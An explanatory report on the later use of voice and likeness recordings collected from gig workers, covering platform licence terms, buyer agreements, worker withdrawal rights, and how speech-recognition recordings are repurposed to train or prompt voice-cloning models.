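# Limits on the later use of voice and likeness data collected from gig workers

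## What do gig workers record, and who ends up with it?

Voice and likeness data are recordings of people's speech, faces and movements. AI developers use them to train software that transcribes or generates speech, animates faces or controls robots. Some recordings come from broadcasts and the open web, and others come from gig workers, who take small paid jobs through an app or website and record themselves, often at home and on their own phones.

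The company that collects a recording can copy it at almost no cost and license it repeatedly. Its customers may then use the recording in ways that nobody mentioned to the worker, including to produce synthetic voices. The worker's contract may or may not restrict this. Data protection law, a biometric privacy statute in Illinois and newer laws on computer-made replicas of real people each restrict some of these practices.

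In this report, the platform is the company that recruits workers, sets the recording task and is the first to hold the recordings. A buyer is a company that licenses or buys the recordings from the platform, usually to train a model. A later use is any use that follows or differs from the one the platform described to the worker at the time of recording.

### Kinds of recording work

Task platforms break a large order for data into thousands of small jobs. Defined.ai, a Seattle company that sells speech datasets, recruits through a platform named Neevo, which had more than 500,000 workers in over 70 countries according to an undated promotional profile by BOLD Awards. In a typical speech job, the app shows a sentence, the worker reads it into a phone, and the platform stores the audio with the text and details about the speaker, such as age and accent. Buyers want variety in those details.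 The same profile cites tests, now several years old, in which commercial recognisers got 19% of words wrong for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Platforms look for voices that earlier datasets left out because of gaps like this.

Appen, an older data company, runs a similar platform called CrowdGen, whose jobs extend well beyond speech. In an advertisement for a *Social Media Video Evaluator* that closed in July 2026, CrowdGen sought people, particularly those aged 18 to 24, to record their phone screens while they watched about 350 short videos.

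On freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr, a client hires a specific voice actor to read a script. The actor deals with the client more directly than a task worker does, but often does not know who the client really is. Voice actors in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* (2025) said it was hard to tell a genuine job from a pretext for collecting voice data. They considered the audition one of the riskiest stages, since an actor usually sends a usable sample before any contract exists.

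Other apps pay for sound and activity that people produce anyway. Neon recorded its users' phone calls and sold the audio to AI companies. In September 2025 it reached second place in Apple's US app store, according to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025). It took its servers offline within days, after a flaw was found that exposed users' data. Silencio, which collects speech, advertises more than two million contributors and over 250,000 hours of audio ready to license. Kled and Luel pay for uploaded or specially filmed material. Verb, a newer app, tracks shopping and social media activity on the user's phone. Its chief executive expects AI labs to be the biggest buyers, though Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) noted that earlier schemes to pay consumers for their data had struggled to catch on.

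Gig workers record their voices or film their faces, hands or whole bodies. Babel Audio's advertisement *English Conversation Partner for AI Training* offers 15-minute audio-only conversations between two people, and another of its advertisements asks for five-minute conversations on camera, with good lighting and a stable frame. In March 2026, the delivery company DoorDash launched an app that pays couriers to record an unscripted conversation in Spanish or to film themselves loading a dishwasher. The company uses the footage to evaluate its own models and those of its partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *DoorDash’s New Paid Gigs Turn Couriers Into AI, Robot Trainers* (2026). Taskverse buys video from head-mounted cameras.

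Much of the demand for such footage comes from robotics. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reported on men and women across India who film their own housework for pay. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of Indian factory workers wear body cameras during their shifts, and that AI companies developing robots buy the footage. The factory workers are recorded while doing their ordinary jobs, so refusing is different from declining a task in an app.

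### What the work pays

Published rates are hard to compare because companies count time differently. The table lists gig rates alongside two better-paid arrangements. *SteerDuplex* (2026) describes a research project on spoken dialogue that paid people for recordings and written material. The Recording Club recruits people to record fifty hours each in a studio and pays a separate fee to license each person's voice.

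| Recording | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls through Neon | $0.15 a minute, or $0.30 if both callers use the app; at most $30 a day | Malwarebytes |
| Audio conversation | $17.50 per recorded hour | Babel Audio |
| Conversation on camera | $50 per recorded hour | Babel Audio |
| Video from a head-mounted camera | $6 per approved hour, plus bonuses | Taskverse |
| Phone screen during social media use | Up to $400 for about 32–35 hours, plus a possible $100 bonus | CrowdGen |
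| Speech and written tasks for research | $25–$40 an hour | *SteerDuplex* |
| Studio voice, fifty recorded hours | $30 per hour worked, plus a licence fee of $4,000–$4,500 | The Recording Club |

Neon's basic rate comes to $9 an hour of talk, and Heise's *For AI training* gives the same range of 15 to 30 cents a minute. A "recorded" or "approved" hour can take much longer than an hour to produce, because it excludes setup, retakes and rejected clips. Minimum quantities can reduce the return further. A Wired reporter earned $1 from Kled after uploading the required 100 items, according to a second-hand summary in AI Directory's *people filming chores to train home robots*.

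The Recording Club estimates a total of about $6,510 per voice, or roughly $130 per recorded hour. About two thirds of the total is the licence fee. The other rates in the table cover a person's time or output, with no separate price for the right to use the voice afterwards.

### From the worker to the finished product

Usually, the worker accepts the platform's terms of use, and the platform pays the worker. The buyer signs a separate licence with the platform, trains a model on the recordings, and sells its own customers access to the model on terms the buyer writes. The worker therefore has a contract only with the platform. If a buyer uses a recording in a way the worker objects to, the worker cannot sue for breach of the buyer's licence unless the licence or local law gives outsiders that right.

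Luel can license recordings collected for one customer to other buyers. *Luel*, a page by the company's investor Y Combinator, describes the process. An AI team submits a specification, Luel posts it as a listing, contributors send in recordings, and the team receives a checked dataset within days. Completed collections then "become ready-to-license catalogue datasets", including conversations between patients and doctors in South Asia. Luel promises its customers evidence of consent along with the data, but a later buyer had no part in the original request and may want the recordings for something else.

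Silencio's sales page markets its speech data for recognition, synthesis and conversational AI. The page shows that recordings can be put to a new use without a new recording session, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens to any one worker's recordings.

Other arrangements involve different parties. A freelance voice actor may contract with the client who uses the recording, under the marketplace's general rules. DoorDash both runs the platform and uses the data. Phone calls also involve the person on the other end of the line, who may not have agreed to anything. Neon promised to record only its own user's side unless both callers had the app, but Malwarebytes doubted that this was technically feasible.

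### An example: two hours for $18

Suppose a worker reads sentences aloud for a platform for two hours. According to the task description, the recordings will train a speech recogniser. At Neon's basic rate of $0.15 a minute, the worker earns $18. The platform later licenses the whole set of recordings, including this worker's, to a maker of synthetic voices, and the worker gets no further payment.

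The worker and the platform are invented, and the rate comes from a different kind of task, but the sequence requires no unusual technology or business. The same two hours would have brought in about $260 at the rate per recorded hour implied by The Recording Club's estimate.

### How recordings train a recogniser or a synthetic voice

To train speech recognition software, which turns speech into text, engineers gather many short recordings, each with a transcript. The model predicts the words in a recording, a program compares the prediction with the transcript, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many repetitions over many speakers, the model can transcribe people whose voices were not in the recordings. Having workers read sentences aloud is convenient because the transcript exists before the recording is made.

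Speech synthesis, or text-to-speech, turns text into audio, and it can be trained on the same pairs of audio and text. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) divides a typical system into three components. The first analyses the text to work out details such as pronunciation. The second, an acoustic model, predicts features of the sound, including rhythm, intonation and timbre, the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. The third, a vocoder, converts those features into an audible waveform. Some newer systems replace the middle stages with a language model that predicts short units of sound, much as a chatbot predicts pieces of words.

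Differences between speakers are mostly an obstacle to speech recognition, but a synthesiser has to reproduce them. Many systems do this with a speaker embedding, a list of numbers computed from a recording that captures how one voice differs from others.

Speaker embeddings were developed for speaker verification, the task of checking whether a recording comes from the person it is supposed to come from. Engineers train a network on speech from many people so that it produces similar lists of numbers for recordings of the same person and less similar lists for recordings of different people. To compare two recordings, the software computes the cosine similarity of their lists *a* and *b*, *a·b* / (|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

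A speaker embedding can be a short list of numbers. *Personalized Causal Low-Bitrate Coded Speech Restoration with Speaker Embeddings* (2026), a paper on repairing compressed speech, uses lists of 192 numbers and averages those from several clean recordings to get a steadier description of each speaker in the training set. At ordinary computer precision, 192 numbers take up less than a kilobyte. A company could delete two hours of audio and still keep the embedding.

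*Speaker-Conditioned Phrase Break Prediction for Text-to-Speech with Phoneme-Level Pre-trained Language Model* (2025) describes how synthesis researchers later adopted these lists. Deep Voice 2 gave every speaker in its training data an embedding, so that one model could speak in many voices. Ye Jia and colleagues then fed embeddings from a ready-made verification model to a synthesiser, which could imitate people who weren't in its training data. Verification and synthesis still share tools. *ProPS* (2026) lists speaker recognition, voice conversion and speech synthesis among the common uses of one family of embeddings.

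A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person. One way to make one is to train a general synthesiser a little further on recordings of that person. Azzuni and El Saddik report that this "few-shot" cloning needs between a few seconds and five minutes of audio. "Zero-shot" cloning skips the extra training. The user supplies a short reference clip and some text, and the model speaks the text in that voice.

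*Confucius4-TTS* (2026) groups zero-shot models by how they represent the clip. Some place the clip and its transcript before the new text and continue in the same voice. Others keep the clip as a sequence of sound units but need no transcript. Both methods preserve fine detail of the speaker's delivery. Confucius4-TTS itself normally uses a speaker encoder, a component that extracts the voice's characteristics from the clip, and also needs no transcript.

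The worker in the example recorded 120 minutes, 24 times the upper end of the few-shot range. The buyer may want recordings from thousands of speakers so that its model learns how human voices vary. In that case, the worker's recordings have only a slight effect on the model, and no product contains a recognisable trace of them. The buyer could also use the same dataset to clone the worker's voice and offer it to customers by name. The legal consequences of these two uses can differ a great deal.

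Voice cloning no longer requires the resources of a large company. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) presents a zero-shot cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone and that anyone can download. Anyone who obtains a clean clip of the worker's voice can therefore try to clone it, even if they never dealt with the platform. The ethics statement in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026) lists impersonation, synthesis without consent and attempts to fool speaker verification as risks.

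These uses set a voice apart from most other things a gig worker might sell. A recording can identify its speaker to software and to anyone who knows them, while a street photograph or an image label seldom identifies the person who made it. How reliably a recording identifies someone is disputed. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) argues that voices are not unique biometric imprints, and that even methods designed to separate the speaker from the recording conditions failed to produce a description of identity independent of context. That is a good reason to distrust a claimed match, but it is less reassuring about cloning, because an imitation only has to convince a relative, an employer or an automated check. The worker also can't replace a cloned voice the way a bank can replace a stolen card number.

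## What rights do workers sign away when they record?

A speaker can transfer rights in a recording by assignment or by licence. An assignment hands over ownership, and the new owner can use the recording in any way the law allows. A licence leaves ownership with the speaker and lets the other party use the recording in certain ways. A broad enough licence can leave the speaker with almost no say over how the recording is used, even though they still own it.

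Unpaid volunteers who record their accents for the online International Dialects of English Archive sign a *Subject Waiver and Liability Release* that clearly sets out what they give up. They assign the archive exclusive rights, including copyright, and accept that it may sell the recordings and distribute them through AI, among other media. They also agree that each recording is a "work made for hire", which under US copyright law makes the commissioning party the author.

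Neon, the call-recording app, takes a licence instead. Its terms show how much a company can obtain without becoming the owner.

### Neon's licence

According to Heise, users grant Neon an exclusive, irrevocable, worldwide, royalty-free, transferable and sublicensable licence to recordings of their phone conversations. Because the licence is exclusive, users may not sell or license them to anyone else, and a user who has already done so is liable to Neon. The restriction applies to the recordings, so a Neon user could presumably still read sentences aloud for another platform.

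A user cannot cancel an irrevocable licence, even after discovering a use they dislike. The licence can still expire, since a contract can grant irrevocable rights for a fixed number of years. But if it has no end date, the user never gets a chance to renegotiate. "Royalty-free" means that Neon pays once, by the minute, and owes the user nothing more if it sells the same call to more customers.

Neon could transfer its licence to another company, such as one that bought its assets. If it sublicenses instead, it keeps its rights and also gives some of them to a customer. The American Bazaar reports that Neon may sublicense through multiple tiers, so its customers can grant permissions of their own. A data broker could buy calls from Neon and license them to a maker of synthetic voices, which could then license them to an advertising agency.

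Neon's licence lets it sell, copy, publicly perform and display the recordings, and make derivative works from them, in whole or in part and in any medium. A derivative work is a new work based on an existing one, such as a remix of a song. A voice clone may not qualify, since a synthesiser can imitate the way someone speaks without reproducing anything they recorded. A user could therefore argue that the licence doesn't cover clones. But users also waive any claims over what Neon or its customers generate from the recordings. If a user sued, a court might refuse to apply that waiver to rights protected by statute.

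Strictly, Neon users still own their recordings after uploading them, because a licence does not transfer ownership. But they cannot license the recordings to anyone else or end Neon's licence, so this ownership has little practical value. The American Bazaar concludes that the data no longer belongs to users once they have uploaded it, which describes the licence's practical effect more accurately than its legal one.

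Neon described its purpose more narrowly to the public than in the licence. It said it sold anonymised audio to vetted companies to help their systems "understand diverse, real-world speech", according to iDrop News' *This App Records and Sells Your Calls*. Many users would take that to mean speech recognition. Elsewhere, in a passage that Malwarebytes quotes, Neon referred to developing and improving machine learning models, AI tools "and related technologies", which easily covers speech synthesis. Heise found no promise in the terms to keep recordings secret or to use them only for AI training.

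Neon's promise to filter out names and numbers does not help much here, because the filtered audio still contains the voice, and a buyer could compute a speaker embedding from it.

Under its privacy policy, Neon lets users opt out when it wants to use their data in a new way or disclose it to a third party that the policy does not already cover. A user who misses the notice has in effect agreed. Neon may also refuse requests to delete data where the law allows. If a user removes the app but leaves the account open, Neon can still record their side of a call when another Neon user calls them through the app. Malwarebytes advises people who want this to stop to close their accounts.

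Users also take on legal risk. They are liable for infringement if they read a copyrighted text aloud during a call or hum a protected melody, and they are also liable if they use the app in a place that prohibits it. Disputes go to private arbitration unless the user mails a letter to a New York address within 30 days of installing the app. The terms also ban class actions, in which many people with small claims sue together. For a user who has earned $18, an individual claim could easily cost more than it would recover.

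These terms date from around the app's launch in September 2025, and Neon may have changed them since. A security failure took Neon's servers offline that month, but the business continued. *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (Aiello, 2026) described Neon in March 2026 as paying users for their calls.

If the worker in the running example had recorded under a licence like this, the platform could pass the two hours of recording to a maker of synthetic voices without breaching the licence. The worker's better argument would be that the task description was misleading. The worker would need to show what the platform had promised and that the promise influenced the decision to record.

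### Neevo's terms for workers

Workers on Neevo, Defined.ai's recruiting platform, accept a general membership agreement and a privacy policy when they open an account. Before each job, they also agree to a shorter document, the Data Collection Agreement or "Transparency Sheet", which explains the role of data collection in that job. According to Neevo's worker help page, *Legal & Privacy Concerns*, this document supplements the membership agreement and does not replace any obligation in it.

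This order of priority could decide the running example. Suppose the sheet for the job mentions only a speech recogniser, while the membership agreement gives the platform wider rights. The worker would have to argue that the sheet limited those rights, and the platform would reply that the sheet only added detail. Neevo explains on its help page that its jobs produce datasets for specific projects of Defined.ai's clients, which gives the worker some support. But this general description is weaker than a promise never to license the recordings again.

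Defined.ai also has a marketplace, and its *Privacy Policy* (2023) covers both the marketplace and Neevo. The same company therefore asks workers for recordings and licenses data to buyers. That should make it easier to hold Defined.ai to any promise it made, since it cannot blame an unrelated recruiter for what workers were told.

Neevo tells workers that their contract is its legal basis for processing their personal data. This matters because people can withdraw consent under European data protection law, but a company that relies on a contract can argue that there is no consent to withdraw. Neevo also asks workers to "consent" to the sheet before each job, which makes its position less clear. Even a signature may not be valid consent to a use that nobody described.

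Neevo will generally delete a worker's account details on request unless something prevents it, such as a payment still due. But it treats submitted work as part of the service the worker agreed to provide, and tells workers that deleting it would be a material breach of the membership agreement, meaning one serious enough to let the other side end the contract and claim damages. Further down the same page, Neevo says only that deletion "may constitute a breach". Its privacy team, which includes lawyers, considers each request individually.

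Workers keep a right to revoke the permissions they have given, which Neevo connects to their honour, privacy and image. A worker who does so bears the expense of withdrawal, including lost profits. Neevo also warns of legal action and of claims for project delays, damage to its reputation and harm to its relations with clients.

The help page gives no upper limit for these costs. If one worker's withdrawal cost Defined.ai a $10,000 sale, the claim would be more than 500 times the $18 the worker in the example earned. A claim that large might fail, because taking one speaker out of a dataset of thousands probably costs the company little, and a court might refuse to enforce a liability so far out of proportion to the pay. But few workers could afford to contest the claim in court, and the warning may be enough to stop them from asking to withdraw.

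Defined.ai accepts much less risk in its dealings with buyers than it places on Neevo workers, who could face a claim for lost profits. Its *Data License Agreement* (2022) excludes liability for a buyer's lost profits and caps the company's total liability at the amount the buyer has paid.

### Defined.ai's terms for buyers

Defined.ai's *Data License Agreement* took effect on 30 November 2022. Its web page carries a 2025 copyright notice, which suggests the company was still publishing the text then. Large customers may negotiate their own terms.

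Buyers receive a non-exclusive licence, so Defined.ai can license the same recordings to any number of them. Buyers may not sublicense the recordings or disclose them to third parties without written permission. These limits are much stricter than Neon's. In the running example, the maker of synthetic voices could not lawfully pass the worker's audio to an advertising agency unless Defined.ai agreed.

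The agreement puts few limits on the kind of model a buyer can train. It describes the data as material for training or testing "speech, NLP, computer vision, and other models", where NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. This description covers both speech recognition and speech synthesis, so this part of the agreement does not stop a buyer from using recordings made for speech recognition to train a model that generates speech.

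A limit on what the finished model may produce protects workers. Buyers may sell models trained on the data as long as they do not make the data available and the models do not output recognisable content from contributors. Defined.ai's examples are recognisable text-to-speech voices and avatars (computer-made figures that move and speak, here ones that look like real people). The synthesiser company could therefore train on the worker's two hours and sell the resulting model, but it could not offer customers a voice that people would recognise as the worker's.

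The wording leaves several ways around this ban. The agreement does not define "recognisable", so it is unclear whether a voice must be recognisable to a relative, a stranger or speaker verification software, which may all give different results. A buyer could also dispute whether the ban covers zero-shot cloning. If a customer uploaded a clip of the worker from social media, the model would speak in a recognisable voice, but the buyer could argue that the voice came from the clip and not from the licensed recordings.

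Defined.ai's agreement is also loosely drafted. It lets a buyer exploit a model as long as the data is not made available "or it does not output recognizable content". Because "or" joins the two conditions, a literal reading would let a buyer who kept the recordings private ignore the second. Defined.ai almost certainly meant buyers to meet both, and the agreement's ban on every use it does not specifically authorise supports that interpretation, but a buyer's lawyer could still argue for the literal one.

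It is less clear whether the condition about recognisable output covers a company's internal use of a voice. The agreement lets buyers use the data in the ordinary course of their internal business, and the condition appears in the sentence on commercial exploitation of models. A buyer that cloned a contributor's voice for its own staff training videos could argue that the condition did not apply because it had sold nothing.

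When the licence ends, the buyer must stop using the data, delete or return every copy and certify in writing that it has done so. The agreement does not require the buyer to delete the models it has trained. It also does not mention speaker embeddings, so the buyer might keep a worker's embedding and still claim to have deleted the data. The ban on recognisable output still applies after the licence ends, because the agreement keeps the section containing it in force.

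### Whether the worker could enforce the ban

If the synthesiser company breaks the ban and sells a voice that the worker's friends recognise, Defined.ai has strong remedies. It can end the licence if the company fails to fix the breach within 30 days. The company also accepts in advance that breaching the restrictions on use would cause Defined.ai irreparable harm. This makes it easier for Defined.ai to get an injunction (a court order to stop), and Defined.ai would not have to prove any financial loss.

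The worker has none of these rights because they never signed the licence. Under American contract law, an outsider can usually enforce a promise only if the parties meant to give them that right, which makes them an "intended beneficiary". An outsider who happens to benefit from the promise cannot sue on it.

A worker's lawyer would argue that the restriction on voices and avatars is meant to protect contributors, because it refers to them and they are the people a recognisable clone would harm. Defined.ai could answer that it protects the company, by keeping it out of lawsuits and helping it to recruit. The dispute would probably be decided by a clause near the end of the agreement, which makes it "binding solely upon to the benefit of" the parties. A word or two is evidently missing, but the natural reading is that only Defined.ai and the buyer get any rights, so a worker who sued the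 buyer for breach of the licence would probably lose.

Defined.ai can also lift the agreement's ban on unauthorised uses without asking the worker, either by consenting in writing or by signing an amendment with the other company. Even if a court treated workers as intended beneficiaries of the agreement, it might have to accept a change that the companies made before any worker had relied on the ban.

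Defined.ai might not learn of a breach. Buyers must keep the records needed to work out what they owe, and Defined.ai may inspect records at its own expense, but buyers do not have to report what their models produce. A worker who heard the voice in an advertisement might well notice before Defined.ai did, and could then complain to the company. The agreement does not oblige Defined.ai to act on the complaint, and it might hesitate to sue a paying customer over one voice.

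The agreement does give buyers a financial reason to follow its restrictions on use. If a third party sues a buyer over a permitted use, claiming a breach of US intellectual property or data protection rights, Defined.ai covers the buyer's losses and controls the defence. A worker who challenged a permitted use could therefore be opposing the platform that paid them. A buyer that breaks the restrictions loses this cover and must also compensate Defined.ai for losses from resulting claims. That could deter a buyer from selling a clone, but only if the worker has a claim that does not depend on the licence, most likely under biometric, data protection or digital replica laws.

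Buyers also have little reason to ask whether workers agreed to the buyer's intended use. Defined.ai supplies the data "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it holds good title, but buyers must acknowledge that, as between the two companies, Defined.ai owns all rights in the data. If a buyer disputes this, Defined.ai can end the licence immediately.

A promise in the worker's own contract would be more useful. A pass-through term is a clause that obliges each later holder of data to keep a limit set by the first contract. If Defined.ai promised workers that no buyer would sell a recognisable copy of their voice, and that it would hold buyers to that limit, a worker could sue Defined.ai for failing to enforce it. Neevo's help page mentions no such promise, although it describes in detail what workers may owe if they withdraw.

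### Terms on other platforms

Appen, the company behind CrowdGen, states on its workforce page, *Global Crowd*, that it requests information about workers "solely for the purposes of the project" and does not release private data on individuals to third parties without their consent. If this promise covers recordings, the platform in the running example could not have licensed the worker's two hours to a synthesiser company without asking again. However, "information collected about the crowd" could mean only profile details such as name, age and address. Because the promise appears on a promotional page, a worker would also have to show that it formed part of the contract.

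Appen, like Defined.ai, stands between its customers and the workers. In standard terms supplied for a British government purchasing site, Appen (2022) describes its contributors as its own independent contractors, and not as the customer's employees, agents or partners. This protects customers from employment claims, and it means that a worker who objects to a customer's use of a recording will normally have to start with Appen.

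Appen is less restrictive than Neevo about deletion, at least for Californians. Its *Privacy Policy for California Residents* explains how to request deletion and promises not to discriminate against anyone who exercises a privacy right. California's privacy statute requires that kind of promise, so the promise may be little evidence of how Appen treats workers in Kenya or the Philippines. The policy also allows Appen to transfer personal information if someone buys the company.

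CrowdGen lets Appen's workers work for its competitors, except on some projects where a customer forbids it. It promises to tell applicants about any such restriction on the project page. Being free to work elsewhere does not give workers back any control over recordings they have already made.

Kled, which pays people for uploaded photos, video and audio, promises never to name a buyer unless a binding court order compels it to. The promise appears on its *Trust Center*, a page aimed mainly at AI companies. Fewer than 1% of Kled's employees can connect a buyer's internal code to a company. Kled reasons that a list of purchased datasets would reveal an AI developer's plans to its competitors.

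Secrecy of this kind would weaken even a well-drafted contract. If Kled's contributors had the right to sue any buyer that cloned their voices, a contributor who recognised their own voice in a product could sue the seller. But they might need a court order to learn whether the seller had obtained the recording from Kled. Buyers, by contrast, can audit their licensed datasets end to end, with a record of each upload, payment and deletion.

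Kled also removes personal details before delivery, including bystanders' faces, identity documents and addresses. It leaves in the contributor's own identifying data, reasoning that the contributor has consented to its use. Buyers often want a file because it contains the contributor's face or voice, so the redaction mostly protects other people.

| Platform | Who can receive the recordings | If the worker wants to withdraw | Source |
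|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | Neon's customers, and companies they license in turn | The licence is irrevocable, and Neon may refuse deletion where the law allows | Heise; The American Bazaar; Malwarebytes |
| Neevo (Defined.ai) | Any number of buyers, who need written permission to pass them on | The worker can revoke but may owe costs and lost profits | *Data License Agreement*; Neevo |
| Appen | The project's customer; a new owner may receive personal information if Appen is sold | Californians can request deletion without a penalty | Appen; Appen |
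| Kled | Buyers that Kled will not name without a court order | Kled logs deletions in its audit ledger | Kled |

Platforms also rely on their terms when critics object to how they treat workers. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier, a platform through which Scale AI hires freelancers to train AI systems. The complaints concern surveillance and identity checks, and regulators have not found any wrongdoing. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejected the allegations and replied that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them. A platform facing a complaint about resold recordings could give much the same answer, so it matters how broad the original terms are.

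Some organisations disclose before recording starts that voices may be used for speech synthesis. Kyutai's *Unmute Voice Donation Project Terms of Use* (2025) states that the project, which relies on unpaid volunteers, covers both speech-to-text and text-to-speech. Under terms from the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA (2024), session fees entitle a developer to build a voice model from the recordings during the term of the agreement. The worker in the running example knew only about a recogniser, and so had no reason to consider a synthetic voice when deciding whether to refuse the job or ask for more than $18.

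## How do recordings made for one purpose end up in synthetic voices?

A company can turn recordings made for speech recognition into synthetic voices in two main ways. It can train a synthesiser on them, usually after cleaning the audio and working out who is speaking in each clip. It can also give a single clip to an existing cloning model, which imitates the speaker. Either way, it may get the recordings from a rights holder who never asked the speaker about this use.

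### Preparing recordings to train a synthesiser

Noisy recordings can still be useful for training a speech recogniser, which has to cope with noise, but a synthesiser learns to reproduce its training audio, including any hiss, background music or cut-off words. According to *ParsVoice* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Faili and Shakery, 2025), a synthesiser also needs complete, punctuated sentences, text that lines up with the sound, and a wide range of speakers. The model uses the punctuation to learn where to pause and how the pitch should move.

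Several of these requirements come from the paper that introduced LibriTTS, a speech synthesis dataset made from reused recordings. LibriVox volunteers read out-of-copyright books aloud so that anyone can listen for free. Researchers turned some of these readings into LibriSpeech, a speech recognition dataset with 960 hours of audio from 2,484 people, and other researchers later derived LibriTTS from it.

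In *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*, a discussion on Mozilla's forum that apparently dates from 2023, one participant pointed out that LibriVox was never meant to supply data for either technology. Another quoted LibriVox's promise that people may use its audio "for whatever purpose you wish". A volunteer who recorded a novel before cloning models existed had therefore agreed to every use of the recording, including voice cloning, which they could hardly have foreseen.

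ParsVoice, a Persian speech synthesis dataset, shows that developers can now automate most of the work of turning recordings into training data for synthetic voices, even without a transcript. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues started with professionally narrated audiobooks from a public Iranian website. Their software cut the audio at pauses, and Google's speech recogniser transcribed each clip. If a clip ended mid-sentence, the software lengthened it by a tenth of a second at a time and transcribed it again. It then trimmed silence and noise from both ends, stopping just before the transcript changed. It also scored each clip for noise, distortion and background music, among other things, and discarded the worst. This left 2,200 of the about 5,800 hours of cut audio.

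The software also had to label who was speaking, so that clips of the same voice could be matched. A cloning model can then train on pairs of these clips, using one as a sample of the voice and learning to reproduce the other from its text. If two people share a label by mistake, some pairs will contain different voices, and the model will probably imitate voices less well.

About 40% of the audiobook entries gave no narrator's name, so Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues computed speaker embeddings and grouped similar ones, first within each book and then across books. This produced 1,815 presumed speakers. They could check 325 of these groups against named recordings. On average, 87% of the named audio in a group belonged to a single narrator.

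These labels show which clips share a voice, but often not whose voice it is. ParsVoice relied on an exception for quotations in Iranian copyright law to publish short excerpts for non-commercial research, and encouraged later users to get speakers' consent before deploying cloned voices. A later user might not know whom to ask if the narrator is unnamed.

Much of this work would be unnecessary for sentences that gig workers have read aloud, because the transcripts already exist and the platform has a record of which account submitted each recording. In the running example, the synthesiser company would mainly need to check the sound quality.

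Low quality can still rule out most of a dataset. *Common Voice Filtered* is a selection from Common Voice, the Mozilla Foundation's collection of volunteer recordings. Its developers used software that predicts how listeners would rate a clip, and kept only clips that scored above 3.75 out of 5, about 7% of the audio. If the same share of the worker's two hours passed, more than eight minutes would be left, enough for few-shot cloning.

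### Using a single clip as a prompt

Recordings that are too poor to train a speech synthesiser can still be good enough for cloning the speakers' voices. Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues judged the Persian part of Common Voice unsuitable for training, but they tested their finished model by having it imitate 42 speakers from that dataset. Listeners rated the similarity of the clones to the real voices at 4.03 out of 5.

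In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Otter.ai cloned the voices of English speakers from Common Voice on a larger scale. They wanted to test how well AI systems transcribe and summarise meetings. A language model generated 160 fictional organisations and scripts for 2,126 meetings between their staff, and a cloning model turned the scripts into 570 hours of audio.

To choose the voices, Porada and colleagues removed clips that were noisy, of unsuitable length or hard to transcribe. They then had the cloning model speak the same sentence in each remaining voice, and dropped the clips that made it stall, repeat itself or produce garbled speech. Each fictional employee got a randomly chosen voice with a matching gender label. The cloning model used the volunteer's clip once, to generate a short sample of speech, and this synthetic sample was the prompt for everything the character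 said afterwards. Deleting the volunteer's clip after that would not have stopped anyone from producing more speech in the same voice.

The clones spoke faster than the volunteers, at about 181 words a minute compared with 135 in the original clips, and paused much less. This might make the clones a little harder for a friend to recognise.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) needed closer imitations for *HEAR Who Said What*, which tests whether AI models that listen to a group conversation can tell who is speaking or merely guess from the words. They replaced one person's sentence in real conversations with the same words in someone else's cloned voice, which changed the correct answer but not the transcript. A model that used only the words would get either the original or the altered version wrong.

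Lee and colleagues made 14,180 altered clips from YouTube conversations for their training data. They kept a clone only if its speaker embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the real speaker's. For the test clips, reviewers also listened to each clone and confirmed that it sounded like the same person.

### Does an open licence amount to consent to cloning?

Porada and colleagues defend their use of Common Voice by saying that its speakers "have consented to broad reuse". Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone use them for any purpose without payment or credit. CC0 also waives publicity and privacy rights in a person's likeness as it appears in the work, which strengthens the argument. However, a court might not extend the waiver to sentences the person never spoke.

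Common Voice forbids users from trying to identify its speakers. Porada and colleagues say they respected this ban. They removed all information about the speakers from the clips, gave the voices to fictional characters, and told users of OSynth not to link the voices to real people.

Lee and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a licence to use a recording is not necessarily consent to "generate novel utterances in an individual's voice". They also argue that replacing a name with a code doesn't make someone anonymous, because people can still recognise the voice.

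They therefore release their synthetic audio only to approved researchers, who must identify themselves and sign an agreement. The agreement forbids impersonation, commercial copying of the voices, redistribution and use in finished products. People who find their voices in the dataset can have them removed from later releases.

Lee and colleagues cloned the voices of people who, by the researchers' own standard, had not consented. Their restrictions reduce the risk of harm but do not amount to consent. The speakers had also agreed to less than Common Voice's volunteers. Their voices came from openly licensed YouTube videos and two older collections of recorded meetings. The person who uploads a YouTube video chooses its licence and may not be the person speaking. Common Voice's volunteers record and submit their own voices, so Porada and colleagues had a better basis for claiming consent.

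### What Common Voice told its volunteers

The strength of that claim depends on what the volunteers understood. In 2019, Mozilla promised to make the recordings available to startups, researchers and "anyone interested in voice-enabled technologies", which includes speech synthesis companies. Mozilla Common Voice tells volunteers on its website that people can use the dataset to build voice applications, which could also include speech synthesis.

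Most of the explanation, however, concerns speech recognition. The project began because data was needed to train speech-to-text systems, according to the Centre for Internet and Society's *Common Voice*. The project's website says that voice technology works badly for many speakers and that models should get better at understanding them. The clips in OSynth come from a newer branch of the project, Spontaneous Speech, in which volunteers answer questions in their own words. The Mozilla Foundation introduced it as a way to help voice systems "better recognize everybody".

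Developers who download the recordings get a similar description. The notes to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (2026) give the intended use as training and testing speech recognisers, and list language learning and language revival as other possible uses. They neither mention nor forbid synthesis. OSynth's purpose, testing software that transcribes meetings, is close to the intended use, but a volunteer might not have expected its method.

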